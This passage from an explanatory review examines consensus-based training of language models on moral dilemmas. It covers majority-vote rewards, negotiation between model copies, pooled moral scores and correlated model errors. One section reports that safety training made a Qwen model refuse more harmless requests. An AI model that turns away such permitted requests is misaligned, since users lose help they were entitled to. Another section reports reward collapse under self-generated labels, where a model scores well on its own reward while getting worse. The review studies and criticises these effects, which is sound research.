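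The researchers measured roughly that alignment for gradients based on correct labels in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on questions where the majority was right. On questions where the majority was wrong, the alignment was 0.0066. The errors, meaning the differences between gradients from majority labels and gradients from correct ones, had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards would produce. The useful signal therefore adds up much faster than the errors as the batch grows.

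They then compared the directions of the combined updates in five models, using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the cosine between updates from majority labels and from correct labels was between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model, so it was 1 within the margin of error. (An estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of noise.)

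The cancellation even helped on questions with wrong labels. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. The combined update still made correct answers more probable on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other questions' contributions.

In the most revealing test, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the cosine between the update from these altered labels and the update from correct labels.

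| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors made the training step smaller but did not change its direction. When the same number of errors followed a common rule, the model eventually moved away from the correct answers. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do unless one also knows what the errors have in common.

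Actual training gave some support to this account. After 20 steps with majority rewards, the researchers tested the model on 134 of the hardest MATH problems, which it had not trained on. The original vote had been wrong on 66 of them, and the new vote was right on 13 of those (20%). The researchers would expect only 7% from drawing a fresh sample of answers, so training on other problems had evidently helped the model with these.

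### Where the cancellation stops

Training with majority rewards was not equivalent to training with an answer key, even though it matched the right direction at each step. On the full set of 500 MATH test problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with majority rewards and 26.2 points with an answer key. But the accuracy of the vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with majority rewards, compared with 9.9 with a key. Much of the benefit of majority rewards therefore came from the model more consistently giving answers it already favored, as the drift formula predicts.

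The errors also added up slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues measured this over only nine steps, and they trained only one model, for 26 steps. That model belongs to the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. After step 15, the model's outputs became sharply more random, and Wilson and colleagues do not analyze what happened next.

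The later study's short runs probably stopped before a collapse would have begun, so they do not contradict the collapses described above. By step 20, the model had trained on about 5,100 questions. Shafayat's model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, with only 16 in each batch, which makes errors less likely to cancel out. This comparison is rough because the two models are different.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly until its errors accumulate. Two of the failures fit this explanation. Subramaniam's single model trained on the same 500 questions in every round. If Rahman and colleagues used their standard batch size, their Qwen model had gone through its 1,024 questions about 31 times by step 500. But repetition can't explain every failure, because the model trained on DAPO began to fail before it had seen all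 the problems once.

The studies also disagree about frozen labels. Shafayat and colleagues found them safer, whereas Wilson and colleagues found that they provided only 63% of the useful part of an update at step 20, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. Both findings can be right, since frozen labels may slow both learning and drift. A developer who can monitor accuracy might use the current model's labels to learn faster and stop training before drift lowers it.

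Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail in one other case, when misconceptions are widely shared. Their experiments don't include moral questions, but a moral slant could easily work like the length rule. If a model tends to favor confidentiality over a family's interest in knowing, that preference will push its votes on hundreds of dilemmas in the same direction. Adding more dilemmas to the batch would strengthen the slant rather than cancel it.

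### What a held-out test can reveal

On mathematics problems, a developer can tell when repeated training has gone too far. Shafayat and colleagues needed known answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, to choose a good stopping point. The model's accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests, so almost any reliable test would have worked. They could not have relied on the training reward alone, because it was highest after the collapse.

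Without such a test for moral dilemmas, a developer can look for a sudden jump in agreement, measure how much the model differs from its original version, and read some of the responses. These checks would catch a model that answers "1" to everything, but they wouldn't show whether a model that has gone from 60% to 99% in favor of keeping the dying man's secret has learned something about the case or merely trained on its own votes.

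Even a complete collapse could be hard to recognize if the model settled on a plausible answer. Zero is an absurd answer to a question about the amount of sugar in a solution, but "Respect the patient's wishes" is a sensible reply to many hospital dilemmas. A model that gave that reply regardless of the details might look principled.

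## Moral conflicts: the systems built so far

There are few examples of consensus training on moral conflicts. In the closest one, *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it negotiate moral dilemmas with a copy of itself. The two copies have to agree on a plan rather than vote, and another model then scores the plan.

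### Negotiating with a copy

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the project. About 40% concern personal relationships, 30% high-stakes professional decisions and 30% everyday etiquette. In one professional dilemma, a hospital has one ventilator left for two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands.

Each agent also gets a persona, a standing instruction about what to put first. The personas come in 25 opposed pairs. One agent may want the cheapest option while the other wants the best resources at any price, or one may seek everyone's consent while the other overrides objections. Some pairs have little to do with morality. In one, the first agent wants the response written as a formal business memo and the second wants a friendly conversation. The program draws a pair for each dilemma from the same list, so the model may have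 practiced the ventilator case with the memo and conversation personas.

Training then works as follows.

1. The model in training plays one persona, and a frozen copy of it plays the other.
2. The agents propose plans to each other. Their instructions are to follow their own persona, take the other's aims into account and increase "Collective Agency", the value that determines the score.
3. After each turn, in which both agents write once, GPT-4o mini judges whether they have agreed on a single plan that someone could carry out.
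4. If they agree within seven turns, the model in training writes a final response explaining the plan, and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5.
5. If they don't agree, the reward is 0.

The program runs eight negotiations on each dilemma and compares their rewards using GRPO. Training changes the probabilities of the words in the negotiation rather than those in the final response, so the model learns to negotiate more than to summarize. The researchers left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its original version.

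### What the score measures

Collective Agency comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*. They define it as "the infinite expansion of agency across spacetime", which is hard to apply to a ventilator. Its four parts are more concrete:

- **Knowledge** is the expansion of perception and understanding.
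- **Benevolence** is a commitment to supporting other people's ability to act.
- **Power** is the capacity to carry out one's intentions.
- **Vitality** is the ability to renew oneself, grow and endure.

The judge gives one score for all four together. A 5 requires a clear synthesis that weakens none of them, a 3 is for mixed or unclear responses, and a 1 is for responses that reduce agency, for example through coercion.

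The rubric calls for a synthesis that benefits everyone rather than a compromise in which everyone gives something up. But in some dilemmas someone has to lose, such as when only one patient can have the ventilator. A response that states this loss plainly could score lower than one that presents it as a gain.

The earlier paper argues that training on a fixed set of values risks letting one perspective dominate, and it presents Collective Agency as a way to let different value systems coexist. Yet Collective Agency is itself a moral view that many people would dispute. For example, it would be rejected by someone who thinks a promise is binding even when breaking it would leave everyone better able to act. Training on a single score for Collective Agency favors Collective Agency over competing moral views on every dilemma.

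### Why lasting disagreement earns nothing

GPT-4o mini's instructions are to deny that the agents have agreed if they are still debating the main plan, if they share only vague principles, or if one of them gave in unwillingly. The last rule is a useful safeguard that a majority vote lacks. It might have caught agent E, who changed sides on the nurse's question only because the others agreed.

The judge must also answer "no" if the agents "agreed to disagree" or postponed the decision, so these negotiations receive a reward of 0 no matter how good the reasons for disagreeing were.

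Suppose the program runs eight negotiations on one dilemma. Two end in plans that score 5, four end in plans that score 4, and two fail. The average reward is 26/8 = 3.25, and the standard deviation is 1.92. This version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − 3.25) / 1.92

| Outcome | Number of negotiations | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, strong plan | 2 | 5 | +0.91 |
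| Agreement, weaker plan | 4 | 4 | +0.39 |
| No agreement | 2 | 0 | −1.69 |

The agents in one of the two failed negotiations might have talked past each other for seven turns, while those in the other might have worked out exactly which facts and values divided them and concluded that neither side had a decisive argument. Both negotiations get −1.69, and training makes the wording of both less probable. If the agents had agreed on a coercive plan instead, they would have scored 1 on the rubric, more than they get for the careful disagreement.

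The failures also lower the average, so every agreement has a positive advantage and training reinforces even the four weaker plans. Without the failures, the average would be 4.33, and those four plans would have a negative advantage.

If all eight negotiations fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from dilemmas on which its copies never agree. It learns to agree more often on dilemmas where they sometimes do.

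In the actual training run, about 3% of the negotiations failed, and their average advantage also happened to be −1.69. A single failure in a group of eight usually has an advantage of around −2.5, so an average closer to zero suggests that failures clustered on certain dilemmas or personas. The personas clearly made a difference, since agents agreed in only 82.5% of cases when one wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted some randomness.

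Since failures were rare, most of the training signal came from differences in score between agreements, and these scores are unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 negotiations with the same rubric, it gave the same score as GPT-4o mini in 28% of cases, and the correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.24. The correlation between two runs of GPT-5.2 was 0.93.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that the two judges still rank the negotiations in the same order on average, which is what GRPO needs. But GPT-5.2's average score rose only from 3.22 to 3.58 as GPT-4o mini's score rose from 3 to 5. An average over many dilemmas is also weak evidence that the judge correctly ranks the eight negotiations GRPO compares, which are all on the same dilemma.

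### What the model gained

On dilemmas not used in training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. The highest scores were near 5 by the middle of training, so the method mainly removed poor negotiations.

The researchers then compared the untrained model, the model trained by negotiation, and a model trained with the 2025 paper's method, in which a single model scores its own responses for Collective Agency without discussion. GPT-5.2 picked the better of two responses, and a win counted only if it picked the same response again after their order was switched.

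The table gives the percentage of wins for the first model in each row. The first figure in each cell is for responses that always use the most probable next token, and the second is for responses with some randomness.

| Comparison | Conflicts: quality of the resolution | Conflicts: Collective Agency | Open-ended questions: Collective Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against untrained | 57.1, 63.0 | 59.4, 62.2 | 51.8, 63.4 |
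| Self-scored against untrained | 39.8, 41.8 | 62.6, 58.0 | 68.9, 68.7 |
| Negotiation-trained against self-scored | 67.7, 72.8 | 49.1, 51.4 | 38.4, 40.4 |

Negotiation training made the model better at resolving conflicts, though the 57.1% is uncertain because its standard deviation over three runs was almost ten points. The self-scored model resolved conflicts less well than the untrained one. It tended to propose solutions that matched the value but were impractical, so rewarding a model only for matching the value does not seem to teach it to settle disputes.

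The gain was weaker on the open-ended questions, which don't call for negotiation and so are closer to what a model faces when it answers alone. When the models answered with their most probable wording, the negotiation-trained model barely beat the untrained one and lost about 60% of its comparisons with the self-scored model. The self-scored model had an advantage in those comparisons because it had trained on similar questions.

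The open-ended questions also come from the 2025 paper, whose examples cover practical matters such as planning a family vacation or reorganizing a home office. The results therefore don't show how well the negotiation-trained model handles a moral dilemma without an opponent to negotiate with, which is the most important test for a developer who wants a single model that gives moral advice.

The researchers ran no ablations. They acknowledge that the gains could come from the negotiation itself, practice on dilemmas, the opposed personas or the reinforcement learning. Training one model on the same dilemmas without an opponent would have been a good first check.

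They also warn that faster agreement may be a sign of "premature compromise" rather than a deeper synthesis of the two sides' aims. The fall from 2.3 to 1.9 turns could reflect either. They suggest measuring how well each plan satisfies both agents, or asking people to judge the negotiations.

### The therapist's secret

One test case shows why the warning matters. A client confesses to a therapist that he committed a serious crime for which another person is now in prison. Reporting it would breach the client's confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in prison. One agent has a persona that honors confidentiality, and the other has one that pursues justice for the innocent.

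The confidentiality agent first suggests looking into anonymous reporting or involving a prosecutor's office. The justice agent proposes guiding the client toward confessing voluntarily, as an act of restitution. The confidentiality agent accepts, and the justice agent suggests adding legal advice and a channel for anonymous reports. The final response recommends that the therapist guide the client toward a voluntary confession to the authorities.

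This is sensible advice, much like D's idea that the nurse should urge the dying man to contact his son. But neither agent's answer covers what the therapist should do if the client refuses, when the therapist would have to choose between confidentiality and the innocent prisoner. The final response still describes the plan as ensuring the prisoner's exoneration without compromising either professional ethics or justice.

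The untrained model recommended a voluntary but anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary, and the self-scored model recommended an anonymous disclosure with the therapist's help. GPT-5.2 preferred the negotiation-trained model's response to both. That preference is reasonable because an anonymous confession might not free anyone. However, GPT-5.2 criticized the untrained model for promising to ensure exoneration, although the response it preferred makes the same promise.

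If an agent had pressed the question of refusal, the negotiation would have taken longer and the risk of a zero reward would have been higher. One example can't show that training removed such questions, but the reward discourages them.

### Pooling moral scores without discussion

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, use a statistical procedure to pool the models' moral scores, without having the models discuss or read each other's answers. If a model deviates from the pooled scores, training then moves it closer to them.

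The data are 42,501 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", which GPT-4o mini rewrote as neutral summaries. Each model scored every case from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five approaches to ethics: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules, and utilitarianism by their effects on overall well-being. Scores near 0.5 indicate an ambiguous case.

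The procedure assumes that each case is in reality either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model has a typical score and a typical spread for both kinds. It starts with a guess at these typical scores and calculates how probable it is that each case is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate every model's typical scores, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Statisticians call this expectation–maximization. The pooled probability comes from

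pooled odds = starting odds × ratio for model 1 × ratio for model 2 × …

where a model's ratio is how likely it is to give that score to an acceptable case, divided by how likely it is to give it to an unacceptable one. A model whose scores for the two kinds are far apart and closely bunched has more influence.

The table shows the typical scores of the four models in the main experiment. The last column gives the formula's result for a hypothetical case that all four models score at 0.6.

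| Model | Typical score, acceptable | Typical score, unacceptable | Ratio for a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 | 0.373 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.658 | 0.418 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 | 0.274 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.529 | 0.401 | 2.3 |

The ratios multiply to about 180. With even starting odds, the pooled probability that the case is acceptable is over 99%, although no model gave it more than 0.6. This is partly reasonable, since 0.6 is a high score for GPT-3.5. But the multiplication also assumes that the four models are independent, and whether the pooled verdict deserves trust depends heavily on that assumption.

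Yuan and colleagues then looked for models that often disagreed with the pool and found that Llama 2 13B did, especially on deontology and utilitarianism. They created new tokens for the names of the two theories, whose embeddings started as copies of the original ones. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model.) Training adjusted only these new embeddings and a small added layer that predicts how acceptable a case is. The loss penalizes both the distance between the model's predictions and the pooled probabilities and the distance between the new embeddings and the original ones. The second penalty discourages training from changing the meaning of "deontology" too much just to match the pool.

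The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, to measure how well a model's verdicts on what is acceptable match the pool's. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Group | Retrained model | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from three developers | Llama 2 13B | 37.7, 59.0 | 41.6, 49.8 |
| The same four and Moonshot | Llama 2 13B | 38.8, 44.9 | 40.8, 46.7 |
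| Four Llama models | Llama 2 7B | 39.8, 37.9 | 43.1, 39.1 |

In the first group, agreement on deontology rose by 21 points. The gain shrank to 6 points when the researchers added Moonshot, a model that often disagreed with the pool on deontology. So the other models in the group affect both how far a model moves and what it moves toward.

A small part of Llama's gain may come from the pooled scores moving toward its own. After training, the researchers recalculated the pool with Llama's new scores, and GPT-4o mini's match with the pool on deontology fell from 78.6 to 77.0.

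In the all-Llama group, training made agreement worse. Yuan and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". That seems generous, since the program still calculated pooled probabilities and trained a model on them, and the clearest sign of a problem was the poor result.

They also tested the pool by adding a fake model that scored every case 0 or 1 at random. A simple average followed the fake model closely, while their procedure was largely unaffected by it. This is an advantage, but random noise is the easiest kind of error to detect, and a group of models with the same slant would look reliable.

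The researchers hold that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and they aim for "coherence over correctness". They also want to separate reasonable minority views from poor performance, which they describe as systematic divergence that probably comes from misunderstanding a theory. But the F1 score doesn't distinguish between the two. A model with an unusual but defensible view of duty would score as badly as one that confused duty with obedience, and the procedure would retrain both.

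### A parliament of moral theories

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose building disagreement into the group from the start. Their automated moral parliament is based on an idea by philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord for people unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible they find it, and the delegates bargain and vote.

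In the automated version, each delegate represents one theory and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the theory. A modifier revises the other delegates' answers to bring them closer to the delegate's theory. An evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the theory. Each answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers, and the answer with the highest weighted total score wins.

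Suppose someone gives deontology and utilitarianism a weight of 0.4 each and virtue ethics 0.2. On the nurse's question, the three evaluators might score "keep the secret" at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, and "keep it, but urge him to contact his son" at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. The weighted totals are 0.64 and 0.76, so the second answer wins even though the deontological evaluator scores the first slightly higher.

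The scores would then serve as training data. A generator would learn from its own evaluator's scores. A modifier would learn to satisfy its own theory and the others together. It would also get a bonus when its revision wins, but only if its own evaluator's score was above a threshold, so that it couldn't succeed as a "people pleaser" that abandons its theory. Neither a majority vote nor the reward in *Learning to Negotiate* includes a comparable check on how well the result serves each side.

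The proposal also lists some likely failures. A modifier might delete the answer it receives and write its own, or add a sentence calling the rest of the answer immoral. Some conflicts may be impossible to resolve by amendment. If the answer is to kill one person to save five, a deontologist who rejects all killing can't make it acceptable by adding a clause.

Ouwerx and colleagues built only a simple version of the evaluator and did not train a model. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The total squared error was 35–72% lower than when the same models gave one score for all three theories.

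This comparison is not very informative, because a single score can't match three different human scores, and the single-score versions also had no examples to learn from. Even the better evaluators differed from the human scores by around 0.22 to 0.25, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

Still, the evaluators' task is easier than deciding what is right. People who disagree about the dying man's secret could probably agree on what a strict utilitarian would recommend, so human scores can serve as rough reference answers for each theory. But someone also has to choose how much weight to give each theory, and there are no reference answers for that.

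### Related systems that leave out a step

Other researchers have models discuss questions of value but don't train on the result. In *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), five agents with different levels of suspicion discuss a request for three rounds. When a user asks where to buy a pet crocodile, the least suspicious agent tries to help and the most suspicious one warns of the dangers. GPT-4 generally preferred the combined response to that of a single agent. On a set of harmful requests, with GPT-3.5 as the base model, the combined response won 52% of comparisons and lost 7%. The discussion takes place after the question arrives and doesn't change the models' parameters. The researchers present it as an alternative to expensive training.

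*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) also relies on prompts alone. Three agents represent people with a stake in a dilemma, and a moderator combines the changes they request into a single proposal. All three agents accepted the proposal in 95% of the cases in a calibration set.

Some newer systems train a model without a discussion. In *MET* (2026), a model trains on its own moral reasoning in several languages, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines training in which a model judges its own moral arguments. *MET* accepts "ambiguous" as well as yes and no, and each answer makes up a third of the training examples. An undecided response can therefore be correct, whereas in *Learning to Negotiate* a negotiation that ends without a decision gets no reward.

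### What developers have published

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon and Arizona State University, 2025) describes the closest method from a large company. Two agents discuss how to answer a request under five written safety policies, covering areas such as hate, fraud and physical harm. They take turns improving the reasoning until one states that it agrees or the discussion reaches its set limit. Another model removes repetitive, deceptive or policy-breaking steps, and a smaller model is then trained on the result with supervised fine-tuning.

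The table shows some of the results in percent. The conventional method trained the models on existing safe responses without any reasoning.

| Model and test | Untrained | Conventional training | Trained on discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, safe responses to real users' unsafe requests | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safe responses to attempts to bypass its safeguards | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
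| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless requests not refused | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

The safety gains are large, but the training also lowered Qwen's general knowledge score by 15 points and made it refuse more harmless requests. Much of the safety gain came from training on written reasoning of any kind. Mistral became about as safe when trained on a single model's reasoning, although it refused harmless requests more often than when trained on the discussion. The discussion apparently helped mainly by making the model less overcautious.

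Kumarage and colleagues also had too little disagreement to work with. For preference training, they needed good and bad reasoning about the same request, but even their trained model's lowest-ranked responses followed the policies well. They solved this by using another model to add harmful beliefs to the prompt. The rejected responses were therefore bad by design, whereas MACA rejects the minority's responses whatever they contain.

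A written policy gives the agents and the final filter a standard to check against, but there is no such standard for the nurse's question. The method teaches a model to apply rules that people have already chosen, and the experiments don't test whether two agents can decide what the rules should be.

Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports that the method increased Mistral's average safety by 96%. This figure matches the average of the relative gains on three tests. The average share of safe responses rose from 53% to 92%. Both models in the experiments came from other companies, so the results are not evidence that Amazon trains its own products this way.

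In January 2026, Anthropic said it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instill good judgment and ethical character, according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026). This approach takes its ethical standard from a written document rather than from agreement among models.

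## Whether agreement is evidence, and how shared biases become fixed

Training on a group's moral verdicts makes sense if agreement in the group suggests the verdicts are right. Samanta and colleagues assume something like this when they call majority reasoning a "normative anchor" for cases where truth is ambiguous. In support, they cite the Marquis de Condorcet, among others, whose jury theorem shows when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. The theorem assumes that one of two options is right, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that the voters' errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful when language models vote on a moral dilemma.

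### What a majority is worth

If five voters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms cover the cases with three, four and five correct votes. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, as in the earlier example. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. Larger groups magnify both effects. With 101 voters, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Neither effect occurs if all the voters make identical errors.

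These figures are averages over all possible votes. A developer who looks at a particular vote also knows how close it was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

where d is the winning margin in votes. The table applies this to five independent voters.

| Vote | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
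|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 40% |
| 4–1 | 77% | 23% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 12% |

A 3–2 majority is therefore no more reliable than a single voter. Yet the DPO version of MACA learns most from the closest votes, which provide the least evidence.

The last column shows that unanimity can even be evidence against an answer if the voters tend to be wrong about that kind of question. The formula also stops working once agents have read one another's answers, because they often conform. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one Qwen model reached 90.1% consensus after three rounds of discussion, but their accuracy was only 60.7%.

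### If there are moral facts

Condorcet's theorem best fits moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the theorem's main metaphysical assumption.

A realist could argue that models are fairly good moral judges. They have trained on far more moral argument than any person could read, and they do well on clear cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models' verdicts on ethics questions closely matched the human majority's, and several models agreed with people on over 90% of commonsense morality questions. If people are usually right about such cases, so are the models, and a vote among several models could remove some of their occasional mistakes.

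However, being right about clear cases doesn't make a voter reliable on dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people can be right about most questions and still usually be wrong about a particular kind, such as court cases in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Dilemmas could be such a kind for models, but they have no answer key, so nobody can tell which column of the table applies.

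Independence is also hard to achieve. Voters who never communicate can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Theorists try to deal with this by grouping cases that have the same shared influences, since votes may be independent within each group. But in some groups the evidence is misleading, and most voters will be wrong. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence.

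Suppose developers trained five models only on texts from a society that accepted slavery. The models would probably agree that slavery was permissible, and agreement from a thousand more models trained on the same texts would add almost no evidence that it was. A moral realist would say that all the models were wrong, but nobody could tell this from their votes.

### If agreement makes a norm valid

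Some philosophers give agreement a larger role. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept its consequences in a free discussion. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. His theory is a form of contractualism, the attempt to derive morality from the idea of an agreement among everyone in the moral domain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

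These theories seem at first to suit consensus training better than realism does. If the right kind of agreement helps to make a norm valid, developers only need to produce that kind of agreement and don't need a separate answer key.

But the agreement has to include the people affected. For the nurse's question, these are the dying man, his wife and daughters, and the son they don't know about. None of the five agents is one of these people or will have to live with the result. An agent could imagine what the son would say, but Habermas criticized Kant for relying on this kind of imagining. In a passage that Blunden (2003) quotes, Habermas requires everyone to test a norm "also from the perspective of his own understanding of himself". The reasons for agreeing also matter. Habermas (1998) writes of "rationally motivated" yes or no responses, which would exclude agent E's decision to follow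 the other four.

Scanlon's test is easier to simulate because it depends on what people could reasonably reject, which doesn't require an actual meeting. Several agents could usefully search for objections on behalf of everyone involved. But counting their votes would be a mistake, because a single reasonable objection defeats a principle. If four agents supported a rule and the fifth found that the son could reasonably reject it, the rule would fail. MACA would put the fifth agent's response in the minority set and train the model to avoid it.

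Critics also argue that Scanlon's test is redundant, because one must already know some moral facts to tell which objections are reasonable. *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (Suikkanen, 2005) defends Scanlon against this charge. If the critics are right, agreement does not make the principles valid, and a developer who relies on it still has to ask whether the agents are good judges of moral facts.

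### If there are no moral facts

Other philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. Some think moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs that could be true. Others think moral judgments are meant to describe facts but all fail to, because no such facts exist. On either view, there is no right answer for a majority to find, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply.

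Agreement could still have practical uses. A hospital might want its staff to get the same advice on similar cases, whether or not there is a single correct policy. A developer could also replace the moral question with a factual one that has a correct answer, such as what most nurses would think of a colleague who told the family. A vote among models might estimate that answer well, though a survey of nurses would be more direct.

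When a question isn't factual, agreement among models shows only that they have similar leanings. That may be a good reason to study those leanings, but not to train a model out of the less common ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

Independence is the one assumption researchers can test directly, at least on questions with an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

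| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs of models shared more errors than expected by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this, because good models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Still, models' errors do not seem to be getting more independent as AI improves.

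These percentages don't carry over directly to a question with two possible answers. If "keep it" is right, every agent that gets the nurse's question wrong must say "tell them", so the wrong answers agree 100% of the time. The relevant test is then whether the models tend to be wrong about the same questions.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically what happens if they do. In its model, each voter's answer depends partly on an influence that all the voters share and partly on an influence of its own. The correlation ρ measures how much the shared influence matters. As the number of voters grows, the accuracy of the majority approaches

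Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is the accuracy of one voter, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For voters that are each right 60% of the time, the limits are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy of an unlimited number of voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 60% |

Even with a correlation (ρ) as low as 0.2, an unlimited number of voters does only a little better than five independent ones.

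*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a legal benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of them. A developer training on the majority's responses would have taught the student the wrong answer to those questions.

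Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task that involves more judgment. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for the same job. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference is reasonable because the models should agree about applicants who are clearly unqualified. But applicants whom most models underrate can't get around this by applying to a company that uses a different model.

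### How similar models are when there is no right answer

The best-known evidence about open-ended questions comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It tested 25 models on 100 requests with many possible good responses, such as writing a metaphor about time. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, different models' responses averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Unrelated responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2. The paper warns that combining several models may therefore add less variety than developers expect.

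The effect is probably weaker than these numbers suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request will be similar in topic and style. They found that 20–32% of response pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored above 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

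Neither study compared the models with people given the same requests. In Schaeffer's own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A model that writes predictable metaphors may still give varied moral verdicts.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' moral judgments with people's. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and 51,776 judgments by Reddit users. They had a model rewrite the dilemmas so that other models would be less likely to recognize them. Then they asked ten models from six families to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a reason each time.

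To compare the reasons, the researchers sorted the values mentioned in them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. The two lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Some narrowing is expected, since dozens of people will give more varied reasons than one model answering dozens of times. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, because a language model identified the values and may have recognized other models' standard phrases more easily than Reddit users' informal writing. But the gap is very large, and it matters for consensus training because agents can only discuss considerations that at least one of them raises. For example, if no agent thinks of the son's chance to say goodbye, no method of counting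 votes will add it.

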